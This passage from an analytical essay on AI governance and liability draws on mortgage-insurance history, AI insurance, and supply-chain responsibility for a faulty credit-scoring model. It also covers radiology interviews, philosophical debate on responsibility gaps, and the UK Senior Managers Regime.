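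Kahn and Kay collected insurance premiums for 1999 to 2016, mostly from the insurers' filings with regulators in Wisconsin and North Carolina, and combined them with a database of more than 15 million mortgages. Before 2008 the insurers charged more for smaller deposits, but on ordinary, fully documented loans they charged borrowers with a credit score of 660 the same as those with 760. Among people who had borrowed up to 95 per cent of the price, about 9 per cent of loans to borrowers with the lower score ended in foreclosure in the crisis, compared with 3 per cent for those with the higher score. Safer borrowers were subsidising riskier ones, and Kahn and Kay find substantial adverse selection as a result. The insurers also nearly doubled their range of products between 2000 and 2005, almost entirely by adding products for riskier loans.

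This differs somewhat from the adverse selection that Ganesh describes, which comes from one side knowing more than the other. The insurers knew the credit scores and sorted their own products by them, but over a wide range of scores they did not charge for the risk. An AI insurer with full access to a developer's test results could make the same mistake.

Insurers may have done this because they were too optimistic about house prices. Bhutta and Keys propose a less innocent explanation, moral hazard. They used three sets of mortgage and insurance data to examine how often insurers rejected applications, how often insured loans defaulted, and how fast lending with small deposits grew around the size limit for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy. They also read company and regulatory filings. They found that insurers greatly expanded their cover of high-risk mortgages at the end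 of the boom, despite the industry's own research on house prices. The published version, *Moral Hazard during the Housing Boom* (2022), adds that insurers did this without changing their prices, and that the expansion prolonged the boom into 2007 and precipitated the collapse of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

Insurers are also subject to moral hazard. An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, and if the claims exceed its capital, its policyholders bear the rest. That gives it a reason to charge too little and hold too little in reserve. Ganesh describes moral hazard only as an effect of having insurance and leaves out the insurers' own moral hazard, which her source also found.

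The danger is greater when losses happen at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 20 firms like the careless one above and charges each the correct 15 million, for a total of 300 million. If the risks are independent, it can expect one claim, which the premiums would just cover. But if all 20 products rely on the same underlying model, there may be a 95 per cent chance of no claims and a 5 per cent chance of 20 at once, costing 6 billion. The insurer would look very profitable until those claims arrived and it failed. Falling house prices similarly hit mortgage insurers with many claims at once, and Keys told Knowledge at Wharton that they might still not be up to the task, despite reforms.

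Government insurers have trouble with conduct pricing too. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for the US government, varied its premiums even less than the private firms. Kahn and Kay note that it tried risk-based pricing for about ten weeks in 2008, before Congress imposed a moratorium, and never brought it back. A public insurer for AI might face similar pressure from developers who don't want to pay more than their competitors.

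### Cover for AI since 2023

In 2023, Ganesh said that hardly anyone had discussed insurance for AI in detail. Insurers have since begun both to sell it and to refuse it. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers losses from malfunctioning AI tools. Armilla first assesses how well a system works, and the policy can pay out if performance later drops below that level. The insurer can therefore track errors that are frequent enough to measure, but such a test would reveal much less about a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that has never happened.

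Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, instead drew up optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026. An exclusion removes the moral hazard because the firm bears its own losses again. But this only deters a firm that could pay for those losses. If the developer in the example has assets of 100 million, it can lose at most 100 million, or 5 million on average, so the release that earns 10 million looks profitable again.

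Compulsory insurance is the usual answer to this problem, and Ganesh's table lists it among the tools governments used for steamboats and aircraft, though she doesn't propose it for AI. The mortgage insurers show that it isn't enough by itself, because Congress had made their product compulsory. A government that required AI insurance would also have to supervise the insurers, and in particular make them hold enough capital to pay many claims at once.

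### Private checks and scarce public capacity

The best argument for using private auditors and insurers is that governments are short of people who understand AI. Insurers also have their own money at stake and can refuse to cover a firm that won't let them inspect it. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company is a good precedent. Founded in 1866, the year after the steamboat *Sultana* exploded, it inspected the boilers it insured.

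Ganesh would probably accept this as a supplement. She writes that insurance has helped governments regulate more than their budgets would otherwise allow, and she lists it among the possible tools for governing AI. She is more likely to disagree about who should hold the information, because she wants a public authority to pool and publicise reports of harm, whereas an insurer has commercial reasons to keep its claims records private. Liability insurers also have little reason to look for harms that no client is legally liable for, so how much they can do depends on how the law divides responsibility among the firms involved.

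## Assigning responsibility when many parties contribute

Ganesh blames the 2008 crisis on banks, insurers, rating agencies, complex products and failed risk models, but she doesn't explain how these combined. In the usual account, a lender made a mortgage and sold it to a bank, which pooled thousands of mortgages and sold investors shares of the repayments. The bank paid a rating agency to grade the shares, the agency used a model to grade many of them as very safe, and an insurer might promise to cover losses. Most of these firms collected their fees early, and much of the risk ended up with investors who had never seen the loans.

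In her table, Ganesh gives collateralised loan obligations as the example of a complex product. These mostly pool corporate loans, whereas the products at the centre of the crisis pooled mortgages, but her point about complexity holds for both.

Ganesh concludes from her historical cases that when many parties contribute to a harm, rules must hold each of them accountable and must not pass the risk to people who can't reduce it. To work out who can reduce a risk, a regulator has to ask what each party could know and what it could change.

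### A refused loan, party by party

In the invented example from earlier, 200 lenders use a vendor's credit-scoring model that misreads the records of people who have moved house twice in a year. Suppose the vendor built it on a free, open-source model that matches financial records to people. The developers of that base model trained it on data in which hardly anyone moved so often, so it loses part of the payment history of people who do. The vendor's model then gives these people a low score, and a loan officer confirms the refusal.

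| Party | Could know | Could change | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of the base model | What data they trained it on, but perhaps not who uses it | Future versions and the documentation | Describing the data and known weaknesses |
| Vendor | How the score performs for different groups | The scoring model and the choice of base | Testing the model for lending; telling lenders its limits |
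| Lender | Whom it refuses, but perhaps not why the score is low | Whether to buy the model; the pass mark; appeals | The decision itself; checking for patterns |
| Loan officer | One file and one score | One decision, if the lender allows it | Careful use of whatever discretion the job gives |
| Applicant | The refusal and their own history | Almost nothing | Giving accurate information |

The applicant bears the loss but is least able to prevent it, which violates Ganesh's principle. She compares such cases with air pollution, where people other than the polluter also bear the harm. The vendor seems best placed to prevent this error because, unlike the base developers, it knows that lenders will use the model and can test it for that purpose. But the lender should answer to the applicant first, since it made the decision and can reopen it. It could then try to recover its costs from the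 vendor.

A party's own choices also affect how much it could know. A lender that signs a contract with no right to test the model has caused its own ignorance, much like a bank that bought mortgages before 2008 without checking the files. If the law excused everyone who lacked knowledge, it would reward lenders for buying models they can't inspect. Regulators applying Ganesh's principle should therefore ask what a party could have learned by insisting on reasonable access.

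### Why AI makes this harder

Ganesh points out that computer vision was once the work of a small group of specialists, but now almost anyone can download a trained model and adapt it. Many parties also handle food, but the food industry has licensed producers, sellers and inspectors, and AI has no equivalent. Each sale in the mortgage chain at least left a contract that investigators could follow. A download may leave no record of who is using a model or for what, so base developers who discovered the fault might have no way to warn the lenders.

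Modular design adds to the problem. Engineers build a system from separate components so that each team can work on one without understanding the rest. Ganesh says this tends to push responsibility down the supply chain, as the base developers leave testing to the vendor, who leaves it to the lender. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, also lists modularity and the supply chain metaphor among four common barriers to responsible practice.

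Trade secrets can stop the buyer from inspecting what it has bought. Ganesh's example is a lawsuit by Houston teachers over a secret system used to evaluate them. The case also shows how secrecy hampers the people being judged.

The law tends to place liability on the end user, who may not know about the risk or be able to reduce it. That seems harsher on a small lender than on a large bank, which can demand access or take its business elsewhere. Still, any user can reject a technology it distrusts, which decision subjects often can't do. The refused applicant could try another lender, but that won't help if it uses the same model.

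### Registers, licences and procurement

Ganesh suggests registers and licences at several levels of the supply chain, so that some duties would fall on the vendor and the base developers as well as the lender. When she wrote, several European cities had public registers of the algorithms they used, and the Dutch government had opened a voluntary register that it planned to make compulsory. British organisations that process personal data already had to register with the Information Commissioner's Office. If a register recorded which base each product used, a regulator who found a fault through one refused applicant's case could trace it to the other lenders.

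She also wants licences or certificates to identify models whose developers have considered the effects further down the chain. One possibility is the *responsible AI licence*, under which a developer publishes a model on condition that people do not use it in certain ways. The base model's developers could, for instance, forbid its use in lending unless it has been tested on people who move often.

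A state grants a pilot's licence and can take it away, but a responsible AI licence is a private permission that the developer has to enforce. Volunteers who don't know who has downloaded their model are unlikely to sue a vendor, and the applicant is not a party to the licence. Careful firms could learn from such licences what is expected of them, but a public authority would have to deal with the others.

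Governments have more direct power over what they buy. Ganesh would amend procurement law to require public bodies to have a scientific basis for using an AI system, consider its future effects and prepare remedies. She also wants them to compare the system with the procedure it would replace, and to focus more on how staff will use it than on its technical features. She offers Canada's algorithmic impact assessment as a model. These rules would not bind private lenders, but vendors that had to produce better evidence for governments might offer it to other customers too.

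### The human overseer

The draft EU AI Act treated human oversight as a way to reduce risk. Ganesh warned that oversight could cause more harm if the law gave full responsibility to a person who lacked the knowledge or control to exercise it. The loan officer is in this position. If a lender in the example refuses 5,000 people a year, the officer would have to find the four wrongful refusals among them with only low scores as evidence. Ganesh added that professionals who hand decisions to a tool may gradually lose the skill to notice its mistakes.

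Her later work studies this issue in hospitals. For *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025) interviewed 22 people between March 2024 and March 2025, half in the United States and half in Britain. Nineteen were radiologists, radiation oncologists (a group that included medical physicists) or clinical researchers, two worked in industry, and one was a former regulator. The researchers chose radiology because it has adopted AI more than other branches of medicine.

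Almost everyone agreed that the clinician who uses an AI tool is ultimately responsible for what happens to the patient. Some cited the law, others cited professional norms or duties to patients, and others cited vendors' unwillingness to take responsibility. A few named the hospital or thought the vendor should share responsibility. Even people who were confident at first became less so when they considered more autonomous systems.

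AI tools had already begun to change who did what. Radiologists, for example, sometimes also had to justify overruling a tool. A British radiologist described cases in which a tool reported bleeding in the brain and a radiologist disagreed. The treating doctor could see both results, and might act on the tool's finding or challenge the radiologist. In one case, the doctor insisted that the radiologist call a specialist at another hospital in the middle of the night.

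There was no such agreement about who should check that the tools keep working. Interviewees suggested individual departments, the National Health Service or an independent body. One American radiologist's hospital lacked the resources to do it and trusted vendors to report on their own products. Volunteers, sometimes including medical students, did much of the work of governing AI. The clinicians were therefore accepting responsibility for outcomes although nobody had clearly taken on the checks they needed to decide whether to trust the tools.

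Ganesh and colleagues see a risk that clinicians will end up in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, where a person takes the blame for a system they barely control. The interviews suggest whom clinicians expect to be held responsible, but they don't show how hospitals or courts have treated actual errors. The sample was small, and all but one of the American clinical participants worked at academic medical centres, which tend to have more money and expertise. If responsibility is unclear there, the problem may well be worse at poorer hospitals, but the study has only second-hand accounts of them.

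The interviews strengthen Ganesh's case for changing procurement law. A British radiologist explained that hospital buyers had to ask vendors for evidence and score it, but had no real way to test a tool on the hospital's own patients. The interviews also show a limit of licensing, since official approval can make a buyer less careful. One radiologist had bought tools believing that a CE mark, which shows that a product meets European requirements, meant they would work on local data.

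### Responsibility as care

Vallor and Ganesh's 2023 chapter offers a broader account of responsibility, describing it as a "relational practice of social care in the exercise of power". Philosophers often treat it instead as a fact about a person to be discovered, or as a set of criteria, such as knowledge and control, that the person must meet. According to the abstract, AI tools can't bear responsibility themselves, but they give people new powers, and societies have responded to earlier powers of this kind by constructing new forms of responsible agency. The chapter uses an episode in consumer finance as an example, but the abstract does not specify which one.

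On this view, the first question about the refused loan is who had power over the applicant. The lender did, and so did the vendor, whose model affects applicants at 200 lenders. Both would have a duty to listen and put things right even if neither had been negligent. In her policy report, Ganesh says companies rarely do this consistently, because they tend to change a design only when the people it harms have enough influence to be heard, a technical fix exists and the company considers the issue important enough.

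The vendor and the lender might both sincerely care and still each expect the other to act, so their concern does not settle who should pay the applicant, or how much. The radiology study, citing the chapter, says governance can help by assigning duties and offices to accountable people in advance and by investigating afterwards how responsibility should be divided.

### Too much responsibility?

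The philosopher Maximilian Kiener edited the handbook containing the chapter, but he rejects the idea of a responsibility gap. He argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. By responsibility he means answerability, which is owing others an explanation or justification of one's conduct. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

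Kiener supports this with an example from Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed. Kiener presents his theory as the best explanation of such cases, but accepts that this argument for it is not conclusive.

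With AI there are many such drivers. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol's software speeds up a car when the road looks clear, and mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused it. Both Carol and Dan are answerable for the whole crash. By the same reasoning, the base developers, the vendor, the lender and the loan officer all owe the refused applicant an answer. But holding everyone answerable is impractical, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

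Part of this dispute is about words. Ganesh uses "gap" to mean that nobody faces the consequences, which can happen even if many people owe an explanation. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the debate to an older disagreement about whether *being* responsible comes before *holding* someone responsible, or the reverse. Among the authors they examined, they found none who both based responsibility on our practices and believed in gaps, but Vallor and Ganesh appear to do both. Their position is coherent if our practices of holding people responsible can lag behind the powers people gain, as when lenders start using a model to refuse applicants before anyone has set up a way to challenge it.

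A responsibility gap can also exist when several people are responsible. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, defines such a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under leading theories and how much we strongly intuit there should be. Da Silva gives the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as a possible case, because individuals were responsible but their joint responsibility seems too small for the harm. Likewise, if the parties to the loan made four small mistakes, their joint responsibility might seem much too small for 800 wrongful refusals a year.

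Kiener replies that a fair and workable system of answerability would leave no need for further blame, except where an inquiry found fault. This may be right about blame, but four sincere explanations do not get a refused applicant a loan. Ganesh's account is stronger here because she wants remedies as well as answers.

Kiener's dilemma is still a problem for Ganesh's principle that rules should hold each contributing party accountable, because an applicant can't pursue four parties over one loan. As a partial solution, Kiener suggests that it may be appropriate to approach the people with the greatest responsibility first. The law could set this order in advance, starting with the lender.

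### Finance's own answer

British banking has a system for deciding in advance who is responsible if something goes wrong. In 2013, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or by saying that everyone had been party to the decision. This led to the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and later spread to most other financial firms. Regulators approve the people in the most senior posts, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed loosening the regime to reduce its cost to firms, partly by requiring fewer approvals in advance.

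The regime is probably the closest financial precedent for Ganesh's principle, although her policy report does not mention it. If the lender had to name a senior manager as responsible for its credit models, that person could demand test results, pay for monitoring or stop using the product, none of which the loan officer can do. Naming the manager also eases Kiener's worry about injustice. He argues that by *taking* responsibility, people can permit others to hold them answerable, and a manager who accepts the post and its written duties has done something similar.

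However, the regime deals with responsibility shared within a single firm, and it applies only to firms that financial regulators oversee. The vendor and the base developers may well fall outside it. The lender's manager could require the vendor by contract to disclose its tests and correct faults, but a small lender may lack the bargaining power, and there may be no contract with the base developers.
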